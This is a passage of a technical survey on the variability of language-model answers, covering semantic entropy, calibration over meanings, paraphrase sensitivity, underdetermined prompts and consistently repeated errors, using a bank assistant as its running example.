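
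The clustering affects the entropy a good deal. If the judge split the six correct answers into groups of four and two because two of them mentioned when the money arrives, the entropy would rise to 1.28 nats, even though what customers learn about the charge would not change.

The table uses what Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, which takes each meaning's share of the samples as its probability. An engineer who can see the token probabilities can use those instead. Long answers then need a correction, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. Both teams average the log-probability per token, though they admit this has little theoretical justification. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, counting samples worked about as well as using token probabilities.

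A sample of ten answers can miss rare meanings. If one customer in 20 would read that withdrawal is barred, ten sampled answers have a 60% chance of not including that meaning. An entropy of zero across those ten answers is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is stable enough for a busy website.

### Using the spread to find errors

Kuhn and colleagues wanted to detect wrong answers, on the theory that a model that doesn't know the answer to a question will give different answers each time it is asked. They tested models from OPT, an early open family, on general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) and on questions about a supplied passage (CoQA). When they sampled ten answers per question from their largest model, which had 30 billion parameters, the answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings on the TriviaQA questions it got wrong and 1.89 on those it got right.

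Semantic entropy achieved an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The method worked best at a temperature of 0.5, because lower temperatures made the samples too alike to reveal uncertainty and higher ones made the answers less accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Nature* with six newer models and five datasets. They focused on detecting what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and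 dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. The classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset from its training questions.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people and split the text into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. High entropy among those answers marked the claim as suspect. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were likely to be true. A later variant in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) skips the questions. It sorts 25 sampled texts by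 whether each supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim, and computes the entropy over those three groups.

All these versions require many samples per request, which takes a lot of computation on a live website. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kossen and colleagues on "semantic entropy probes", small classifiers designed to give the same signal without repeated sampling.

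The method also cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, since the entropy is then zero. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that, across seven datasets, the answers all had the same meaning for between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations. Token probabilities helped with these cases on six of the seven datasets, but the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

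*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the logits instead. The softmax discards their overall level, so logits of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 11. The paper treats a higher level as a sign that the model has seen more relevant training data. Across two models and two datasets, its score raised AUROC by 3 to 6 percentage points over semantic entropy. On questions where every sample had the same meaning, it reached between 59% and 67%, a modest improvement on the 50% for semantic entropy, which is the same for all such questions. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so training gives the level no fixed meaning, and the score may not carry over from one model to another.

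### Calibration over meanings

The bank would learn more from its ten samples if the share of answers with a given meaning matched the chance that this meaning is right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, call this semantic calibration. For each question, they sample 50 answers at temperature 1, reduce each to a short standard form such as "Paris", and take the share of the most common one as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, the most common answer is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

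It is not obvious that any model should have this property. A base model, one trained only to continue existing text, learns to predict tokens, and nobody trains it to estimate how often its meanings are right. Nakkiran and colleagues explain how calibration could emerge anyway. In training, the loss on a text $s$ is $-\ln P(s)$, so the model pays a penalty for giving a low probability to what people actually wrote. That probability splits into two parts:

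$$\ln P(s) = \ln P(c) + \ln P(s \mid c),$$

where $c$ is the meaning of $s$. Suppose that on a certain group of questions the model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite meaning, which is right only 60% of the time. The part of the average loss that depends on this confidence $q$ is

$$-(0.6 \ln q + 0.4 \ln (1-q)).$$

This is 0.696 at $q = 0.7$ and 0.673 at $q = 0.6$. The model could therefore lower its loss by slightly reducing the probability of every wording of its most likely meaning, all in the same proportion. If training makes every easy improvement, the overconfidence should disappear.

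A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to adjust the probabilities for the first token, before it has written anything that commits it to Paris. This is easy only if the model can already estimate which meanings its answer is likely to have. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They also prove that a model that can track its own confidence as it writes needs only a small extra circuit to make the adjustment. It is plausible, but only assumed, that training finds such improvements.

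The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, on questions like those in their training data. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training that rewards preferred answers, or when a model reasons at length and cannot predict its conclusion. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the results largely fit the theory. Nearly all base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

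Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident, and the kind of tuning mattered. Among three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Written reasoning harmed calibration on mathematics, sometimes by making models underconfident rather than overconfident. When base models reasoned about school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it appeared in a smaller share of runs than that accuracy warranted. The researchers also trained a small add-on to predict the spread of a model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose spread was easier to predict were better calibrated, as the theory requires.

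The assistant on the bank's website is almost certainly an instruction-tuned model, and may well reason before it answers. The engineer therefore cannot assume that an answer given in six runs out of ten has a 60% chance of being right without checking this on the bank's own questions. Calibration also conflicts with stability across runs. A model that gives the same meaning every time has a confidence of 100% on every question, so it is calibrated only if it is never wrong. When such a model does make a mistake, there is no variation between runs to warn the engineer.

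### The case for keeping the variation

Joshi and colleagues take that argument much further in *Stochastic CHAOS*, which they wrote in reply to Thinking Machines Lab's work on batch-invariant kernels. They distinguish three goals: bitwise determinism, the loose semantic stability described earlier, and distributional reproducibility. The last means the same spread of outputs, so that if 73% of answers begin with "Yes" this week, 73% should do so next week, on any hardware and under any load. They would keep bitwise determinism for debugging, regression tests and some kinds of training, and make the other two the normal aim. They make four claims about what determinism does:

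1. It encourages developers to tune models to benchmarks, because each question has one official output and one score.
2. It hides abilities that appear only when a model can try several answers.
3. It reduces many possible lines of reasoning to a single brittle one.
4. It makes models look safer than they are, because rare dangerous outputs do not show up in a single run.

To test the first claim, Joshi and colleagues took four tasks from GLUE, an older benchmark of language understanding, and rewrote the questions without changing the right answers. They then measured how much of its original accuracy each of 17 models kept. Each model answered each question once with greedy decoding and then ten times with sampling, where the most common of the ten labels counted as its answer. GPT-4o kept 75% to 84% of its accuracy with greedy decoding and 87% to 93% with sampling. Most other models showed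 the same pattern, though a few did slightly better with greedy decoding on one task.

For the second claim, open models labelled reviews and online comments for sentiment and sarcasm after seeing a few examples. A vote among 16 samples beat greedy decoding by 8 to 22 percentage points in most cases. LLaMA-3 70B, one of the strongest models, gained only about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm. The gains were largest when the samples disagreed moderately, and close to zero when they nearly all agreed or were split almost evenly between labels.

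Greedy decoding can be less accurate than a majority vote over sampled answers because it picks the most probable token at each step, which may not lead to the most probable meaning. Suppose the bank's assistant starts with "No" 40% of the time, "Yes" 35% and "You" 25%, and that only "Yes" and "You" lead to the correct rule. Sampled answers are right 60% of the time, so a vote over many of them is usually right, but greedy decoding always starts with "No" and is always wrong.

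These experiments change two things at once, however: they replace greedy decoding with sampling, and one answer with ten or 16. The vote seems to do most of the work. For one model, Mistral-7B, Joshi and colleagues report that the gain shrinks towards zero with fewer than four samples, so randomness by itself bought little. A vote also makes the final output more predictable. They give the example of a model that is right on 60% of draws, for which a majority of nine is right 73% of the time. With 25 draws the figure rises to 85%, and with 101 to about 98%. Anyone who wants the bank's assistant to give the same meaning every time should welcome that result. (If the most common meaning is wrong, more votes make the error more reliable too.)

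Reproducibility also doesn't require greedy decoding. Joshi and colleagues define bitwise determinism so that it excludes sampling, but SGLang's deterministic mode draws tokens at random from a recorded seed. An engineer can sample 16 answers with 16 different seeds, take the vote, and later replay the whole procedure bit for bit. Recording the seeds doesn't change how much the answers vary. The variation disappears only if the engineer gives every request the same seed. This also answers the third claim, since 16 seeds can produce 16 different lines of reasoning, all repeatable. The evidence counts against relying on a single greedy answer, whether to evaluate a model or to use it.

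Some of the evidence is also weak. The plot of accuracy against the number of samples is labelled "placeholder". According to the text, accuracy was still rising at 64 samples in four representative models, but the gain for Mistral-7B collapses beyond 32, which is unusual for a majority vote.

In another test, models wrote summaries with instructions about length, content and style. Taking the best of eight samples raised LLaMA-3's success rate from 48% to 64%. But the program chose the best summary using the same scores that defined success, and one of those scores compares the summary with a human-written reference, which a deployed system would not have. The result shows that good summaries exist among the samples, but not whether a deployed system could identify them.

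The safety claim is the best supported, whatever the quality of the experiments, because it follows from arithmetic. Suppose that one in 1,000 sampled answers to a request is dangerous. A test with one greedy answer will probably miss it, but an assistant that samples will produce about 1,000 dangerous answers if it receives the request a million times. Even a tester who samples needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing one. Tests should therefore use the same settings as the deployed assistant, and far more than one run. Making the deployed assistant greedy would remove the rare answer to that request, but Joshi and colleagues point out that once an attacker finds a wording that works, it works every time.

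### Requests with many good answers

A question about a bank charge has one right answer, but many requests have several good ones. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, filtered short English requests to GPT-4 from a public collection of chats and found 26,070 that allowed many good answers and 8,817 that did not. If the bank's marketing team asks for a slogan ten times, the model has failed if all ten mean the same thing. A sensible specification for such a request limits the tone and the facts but lets the idea vary.

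Models may already vary too little on open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues sent 100 such requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. They converted each answer to a list of numbers and compared these lists by cosine similarity, where 1 is the closest match. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

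A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what varied answers would score. Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but say that this only gives a sense of the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in a similar style, but not all of it, since the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

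Counting ideas directly shows more clearly how often answers repeat. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. The figure was 90.2% in answers from 43 of the original study's models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so these figures overstate how often models repeat ideas in general.

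They also tried changing the prompt, for example by asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images. All five new wordings increased the spread of the answers by most measures. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 34%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the quality of the metaphors was not checked.

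Whether people would give more varied answers is unknown. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that repeatedly uses it may be reproducing what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers for comparison, but left it out of their results because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

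## Keeping the same meaning when the request is reworded

Paraphrase invariance means that requests with the same meaning get answers with the same meaning. Tests of repeat stability cannot check for it, because they never change the request.

The usual test comes from software engineering, where metamorphic testing checks a program whose correct output nobody knows. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then looks for that effect. For a paraphrase, the expected effect is none. De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested models on reasoning problems in this way. They rephrased each problem, reordered its facts, padded it out, cut it down, and presented it as an exam question or a business task. (For agents, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the state the agent leaves behind, such as a booked meeting,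 rather than the text.)

Such a test requires paraphrases that preserve the meaning of the original. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite benchmark questions and discarded near-copies. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4.1-mini rated it as requesting exactly the same information and a second model classified each version as entailing the other. Human annotators agreed with this assessment for 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. A few apparent failures may therefore come from rewrites that changed the meaning, although a stricter check with several judges did not change the conclusions.

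### Early results and the effect of scoring

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, put each question to a model in four rewordings and measured how often pairs of answers agreed:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} s(y_i, y_j),$$

where $s$ is 1 if answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ mean the same and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 53.9%. When they kept the wording and varied only the temperature, it scored 82.1%. The model sampled its answers in both cases, so the gap of 28 points is a rough estimate of what rewording added to the ordinary variation.

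Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the capital letters, colons, spacing and option labels (such as "(A)" or "[A]") in prompts without changing the words. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B on one task differed by 76 percentage points between formats. The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points.

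Most of their results came from a scoring method that takes the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such rigid scoring creates much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. It can mark a correct answer wrong because its form is unexpected, and some prompts produce more of these answers than others. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether the written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

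Their own human grading shows that some sensitivity remains. Annotators marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The figure was 88% for short factual questions and only 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On the other 27%, correctness varied with the template, even though average accuracy hardly changed. The templates reworded only the instructions around each question, whereas a bank's customers reword the question itself.

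### Steady averages, changing answers

Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions and tested 13 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1, with greedy decoding. They graded each answer as right or wrong, or, on factual questions, as right, wrong or not attempted. For each question, they compared the verdict on the original wording with the most common verdict across all the wordings.

| Model and test | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority verdict | Questions whose majority verdict differs from the original | Questions with at least two verdicts |
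|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (short facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

Accuracy stays level because the changes cancel out. If seven questions in 100 go from right to wrong and seven go from wrong to right, accuracy is the same even though 14 of the verdicts have changed. Comparing verdicts also undercounts the changes, since two different wrong answers both count as "wrong". Some of the changes in the GPT models may come from rounding rather than rewording, because greedy decoding on a hosted model still varies a little from run to run.

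Newer models show the same pattern. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), models answering questions about images of tissue changed 8% to 23% of their answers after paraphrasing, though their accuracy stayed the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in four models on 262 reworded prompts about what to attend to first, but it compared overall rates, which can hide changes that cancel out. *Magenta* (2026) reports that K2-Horizon-375B's score on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition fell from 90.0% to 86.7% when the problems were reworded, and that the score of its 7-billion-parameter version fell from 80% to 70%.

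Larger models are not reliably steadier. Among six Qwen 3 models, Faghih and colleagues found that both size and written reasoning helped on average. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested models that score a robot's progress, found that larger models tended to be more sensitive to wording, and that reasoning made GPT-5.1 steadier but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less steady. De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that size does not predict robustness, but their evidence is mixed. The smaller model was more stable in the Qwen3 family (79.6% of responses against 69.7%), while the larger one was more stable in the other two families with more than one size. They ran only 19 problems, once each, and called a response stable if its similarity to a reference solution shifted by less than 0.05, a measure on which "The charge is £100" and "The charge is £200" could easily count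 as equivalent.

It is also hard to predict which rewordings will cause trouble. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) found that paraphrases that broke a small model's answers were similar in length and grammatical complexity to those that did not. The type of change does matter in some tasks. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), shuffling the premises of spatial puzzles changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the premises as well, which can turn "A is in front of B" into "B is behind A", lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

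One remedy is to have the model reword the question before answering it. Faghih and colleagues found that this produced more right answers in six of seven models on SimpleQA, but it also made some models less likely to decline to answer. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong ones from 39.5% to 68.2%. Raj and colleagues instead showed a model several of its own answers and had it choose one. For text-davinci-003, agreement between answers to reworded questions rose from 53.9% to 88.9%, with almost no change in accuracy.

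### Requests that leave the answer open

These failures mostly involve clear questions with one right answer. Other requests do not contain enough information to settle the answer, and a better model cannot fix that. Van Doren's essay *Nondeterminism's not the problem* argues that prompts in general are like this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A programming language has a specification that fixes what every program must do. Java's runs to 892 pages.
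2. Nothing comparable fixes what a model must output for a given prompt.
3. People can rely on an output without checking it only if something fixes what it must be. (Van Doren leaves this premise unstated.)
4. People therefore have to check what a model produces, and making the model deterministic would not change that.

To support the last step, Van Doren imagines a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) that chooses at random where in the processor to store each value. The machine code would differ every time, but programmers could trust the compiler as much as before. The argument also explains why compilers don't have a paraphrase problem. In Java, `x + x` and `2 * x` mean the same thing for whole numbers, so any correct compiler must make them give the same result.

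To test the second premise, suppose the assistant's instructions include the sentence "Early withdrawals carry a charge of 1% of the amount withdrawn", and nothing defines "early". A customer's term ends on a Sunday, and she wants to withdraw £10,000 on the Friday before. She pays £100 if "early" means before the term ends, but nothing if the bank treats the last working day as the end of the term. The instructions fit both readings, so the premise holds here. However, a customer who withdraws the same amount six months before the end pays £100 on either reading. Ordinary English and arithmetic determine that answer as firmly as Java's specification determines the value of `x + x`. The premise is therefore too strong, because a prompt fixes some answers and leaves others open. Some programming languages also leave some results open. For example, the C standard does not define what happens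 when a program reads past the end of an array.

In the terms of *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, a request for an advertising slogan is answerable but not uniquely answerable, because many slogans would be acceptable. The question about Friday, by contrast, has one right answer, which the bank could look up, but the prompt does not determine it. If the assistant answers £100 to one customer and £0 to another who words the question differently, it has filled in the missing information in two different ways. It should instead say that the answer depends on how the bank defines the end of the term.

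Van Doren makes two objections to the suggestion that people should write more precise prompts. The first is that a prompt with exact semantics becomes a program and loses the convenience of plain language. That exaggerates the problem for the bank, which needs to add only one sentence: "A withdrawal is early if it takes place before the date on which the term ends." The second is that a precise prompt does not make the model follow it, so something outside the model still has to check the output. This objection is much stronger, because GPT-4.1's verdicts varied with the wording on 15% of school mathematics problems, even though those problems are unambiguous.

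Van Doren slightly overstates the case by also calling determinism "completely irrelevant". If the bank's website offered 20 fixed questions as buttons, its staff could check each answer once, and a deterministic assistant would repeat the checked answers to everyone. These checks would not protect customers who type their own questions.

### When examples force an answer

Many prompts contain worked examples instead of a rule, and the model has to infer the rest. *Finite Certificates* gives an exact test of whether the examples settle a new question, for the case where the hidden rule is linear. Suppose that the bank charges a fixed fee for each transfer abroad, replacement card and paper statement, and adds them up. The prompt does not list the fees but gives two past bills:

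| Transfers | Cards | Statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | £3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | £4 |

A customer who orders one transfer, one card and two statements will pay £7, because her order is the sum of the two examples. The prompt determines this total without giving any individual fee. But it doesn't determine the cost of one transfer and one card. If statements are free, the other fees are £3 and £4, and the total is £7. If a statement costs £1, the other fees are £2 and £3, and the total is £5.

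In general, write each example as a row $a_i$ of quantities with total $b_i$, and stack the rows into a matrix $A$. Let $w$ be the unknown list of fees and $q$ the new order. Every $w$ that fits the examples gives the same total for $q$ exactly when $q$ lies in the row space of $A$, which means that multiples of the rows add up to it:

$$q = c_1 a_1 + \dots + c_n a_n.$$

If such multiples exist, the total must be $c_1 b_1 + \dots + c_n b_n$, whatever the fees are. If they do not, some change to the fees will alter the total for $q$ without altering any example's total. In this case, adding £1 to the statement fee and taking £1 off each of the others leaves both bills unchanged but lowers the combined price of a transfer and a card by £2.

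Either result comes with evidence that a program can check without knowing the fees. The multiples (here, one of each row) are enough to show that the answer is forced. If the answer is open, two lists of fees that fit all the examples but give different answers for the new order are enough to show it.

The paper proves the criterion for finite number systems, which allow exact counts, although the same reasoning works for ordinary prices. If all quantities and fees are numbers from 0 to 4 and sums keep only the remainder after division by 5, five lists of fees fit the two bills. Of the 125 possible orders, the bills force the totals of 25. With $n$ random examples, the chance that they force every total is

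$$(1 - 5^{-n})(1 - 5^{1-n})(1 - 5^{2-n})$$

for $n$ of at least 3, which comes to 76% for three examples and 99% for five.

The criterion separates two kinds of paraphrase failure. Shuffling the bills or writing them out as sentences does not change the row space. If the model's total for a forced order changes after such a rewording, at least one of its answers is wrong. If the order is open, the model may only have made a different guess.

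Real prompts seldom guarantee that the rule is linear. If the bank might give a discount on large orders, even the £7 is no longer certain. The paper also gives a more general result for any finite list of possible rules: the examples settle a question exactly when, for every two rules that fit the background information and disagree on the question, at least one example distinguishes them. In the case of "early", a withdrawal six months before the end fits both definitions, so adding more examples like it doesn't help. One example of a withdrawal on the final Friday separates them. The paper proves that finding the smallest set of examples that settles a question is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

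### Whether the rewording changed the answer

When an assistant samples its output, different answers to two wordings do not show that the wording caused the difference, because the same wording might also have produced both. Suppose 27% of customers who write "withdraw early" are told "No", compared with 35% of those who write "break my deposit". Switching to the second wording clearly raises the chance of a "No" by 8 percentage points. It is less clear what a particular customer who wrote "withdraw early" and was told "Yes" would have been told after writing "break my deposit".

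One approach holds the randomness fixed. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes versions of it by Chatzi and colleagues and by Ravfogel and colleagues. Their sampler draws a random number $g_i$ for each token $i$, from a particular distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest value of

$$\ln p_i + g_i,$$

which selects each token with exactly its probability $p_i$. To find out what another wording would have produced, the program keeps the same $g_i$ and uses the new probabilities. This guarantees a property called counterfactual stability. A different answer can replace the original one only if the rewording raised its probability by a larger factor.

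Beckers treats the draw itself as a basic chance event, with no hidden noise to hold fixed. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so the answer to one prompt carries no information about the answer to another. What the customer might have read is then just what the model outputs on the other wording, with its usual probabilities. If the first token settles the answer, the two accounts give these results:

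| The customer wrote "withdraw early" and read | Chance of "No" with "break my deposit", noise fixed | Chance of "No" with "break my deposit", Beckers |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 11% | 35% |
| "No" | 100% | 35% |

The 11% is the 8-point increase divided by the 73% of customers who read "Yes". The fixed-noise figures average 35% over all customers, so the accounts differ only in their figures for individual customers.

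Beckers objects that the outputs do not determine the fixed-noise answer. Other ways of turning random numbers into tokens give the same 27% and 35%, but put the first figure in the table anywhere from 11% to 48%. Using the real sampler does not help much. If its seed comes from the clock, the answer to "What if she had worded it differently?" can differ from the answer to "What if she had worded it differently and it had been Wednesday?", even though the day is irrelevant to the first question. Beckers's account needs no access to the sampler, because anyone can run the other wording many times and count the results. Those who want counterfactual stability can add it as an extra condition, but it is a poor default for explaining an output because it favours answers close to the original.

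For a complaint to the bank, Beckers's account seems the better guide. The two percentages show whether a wording makes the wrong answer more likely, which is what the bank can act on. Fixed noise still helps measure them. To detect a rise from 27% to 35% with a standard test and an 80% chance of success, an engineer needs about 500 independent answers to each wording. If the two runs in each pair use the same random numbers, about 100 pairs are enough in this example, because the noise that affects both runs alike cancels out. Longer answers would probably benefit less, since their texts soon diverge.

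Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so the engineer can run the other wording and compare the answers. But the result can mislead if the deployed assistant samples. A rewording that lowers the probability of "Yes" from 51% to 49% reverses the greedy answer, although it affects only two customers in 100. A drop from 95% to 55% doesn't change the greedy answer, but it gives another 40 customers in 100 the wrong rule.

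## Consistent answers and true answers

Because stability and truth are separate properties, an assistant's answers can combine them in four ways.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Every run says that early withdrawal carries a 1% charge. | Every run says that early withdrawal is free. |
| Unstable | A customer asks for a branch that opens on Saturdays. One run names Leeds and the next names York, and both do open. | One run says that the charge is 2%, and the next says that the bank doesn't allow early withdrawal. |

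Many unstable assistants fall between the two columns, because some runs give the right rule and others don't.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the authors, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Greedy decoding would probably have produced the same wrong date each time, and a user who repeated the question to check would have been reassured when the answers agreed.

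Making an assistant more repeatable can therefore make it give a wrong answer every time. Suppose that 55% of the bank assistant's answers say there is no charge and 45% correctly say the charge is 1%. If the engineer has the assistant sample many answers and return the most common meaning, every customer will read that there is no charge. Semantic entropy falls from 0.69 nats to zero, while the share of misled customers rises from 55% to 100%. If the two shares were swapped, the same change would give every customer the correct answer, and entropy would fall by the same amount. The engineer can tell which has happened only by checking the answers against the bank's actual terms.

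### Errors that every run repeats

Consistency checks such as semantic entropy catch arbitrary guesses, like the three birthdays, but miss errors that the model repeats.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all share its meaning. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As model size increased, errors that varied between runs fell sharply, but self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

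Tan and colleagues then measured how well several methods detect each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two datasets. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
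| Probe on the model's internal activity, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

When a model gives a wrong answer with the same meaning in every sample, semantic entropy is zero, the lowest possible score. Correct answers can only score the same or higher, so semantic entropy can do worse than guessing at detecting these errors.

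The method in the last row passes the first model's answer to a second model, and a small classifier checks the second model's internal activity for signs of error. This helps because different models rarely repeat the same errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model would help the bank less with questions about its own charges, which may not be in either model's training data.

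Some confident errors occur even though the model can produce the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model answered correctly every time under a direct prompt and put them in other prompts with the same meaning. Some of these prompts produced wrong answers, and in 9% to 43% of such cases the model was highly certain. The three models they tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for much larger ones. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), found that many errors of this kind combine a high answer probability with low semantic entropy. The certainty of correct answers varied widely, so a certainty cut-off strict enough to catch the errors would also flag many right answers.

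Repeating the question can't expose these errors, but changing the prompt, even just its language, sometimes can. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the capital of Irion County. The model correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but gave wrong answers in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. A bank that tests its assistant only in English would not find such an error, however often it repeated the test.

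Tan and colleagues don't know what causes repeated errors, though they suggest misconceptions common in the training text and biases from later training as possible causes. The theory of errors that come from guessing is more developed.

### Generating text and judging it

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that hallucination has an ordinary statistical cause. Their main theorem formalizes the idea that generating valid text is at least as hard as distinguishing it from invalid text.

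Take a set of plausible statements and divide it into the valid ones, $V$, and the errors, $E$. A base model gives each statement $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to $E$. Now set the model a classification test. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution $p$, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and the other half come from $E$ at random. The model's verdict on a statement is "valid" if $\hat p(x)$ is above $1/|E|$ and "error" otherwise. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") for the share of verdicts that are wrong. Then

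$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The first correction term is small when wrong statements far outnumber valid ones. The second is a measure of miscalibration,

$$\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|,$$

where $A$ is the set of statements above the threshold. It is small if the model generates such statements about as often as they occur in real text.

A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the model knows nothing about someone and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, 364 of them wrong. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the verdict is always "error". This verdict is mistaken only for the real date, which makes up half the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 1/2. Since no date is above the threshold, $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$, and the true error rate is 364/365. Both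 round to 99.73%.

The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the misclassified statements are all errors. Each one appears in the test with probability $1/(2|E|)$, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|E|$. The model's error rate above the threshold is therefore at least twice its misclassification rate there.

Let $B$ be the set of all statements below the threshold. The misclassified statements in $B$ are the valid ones, and they make up $p(B)/2$ of the test because half of the test comes from $p$. The model's output falls in $B$ with probability at least $p(B) - \delta$. At most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability can be valid text, because $B$ contains at most $|V|$ valid statements, each with probability at most $1/|E|$. The rest, at least $p(B) - |V|/|E| - \delta$, is error. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

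For questions and answers, Kalai and colleagues replace $|V|/|E|$ with the largest number of valid answers any question has, divided by the smallest number of wrong answers any question has.

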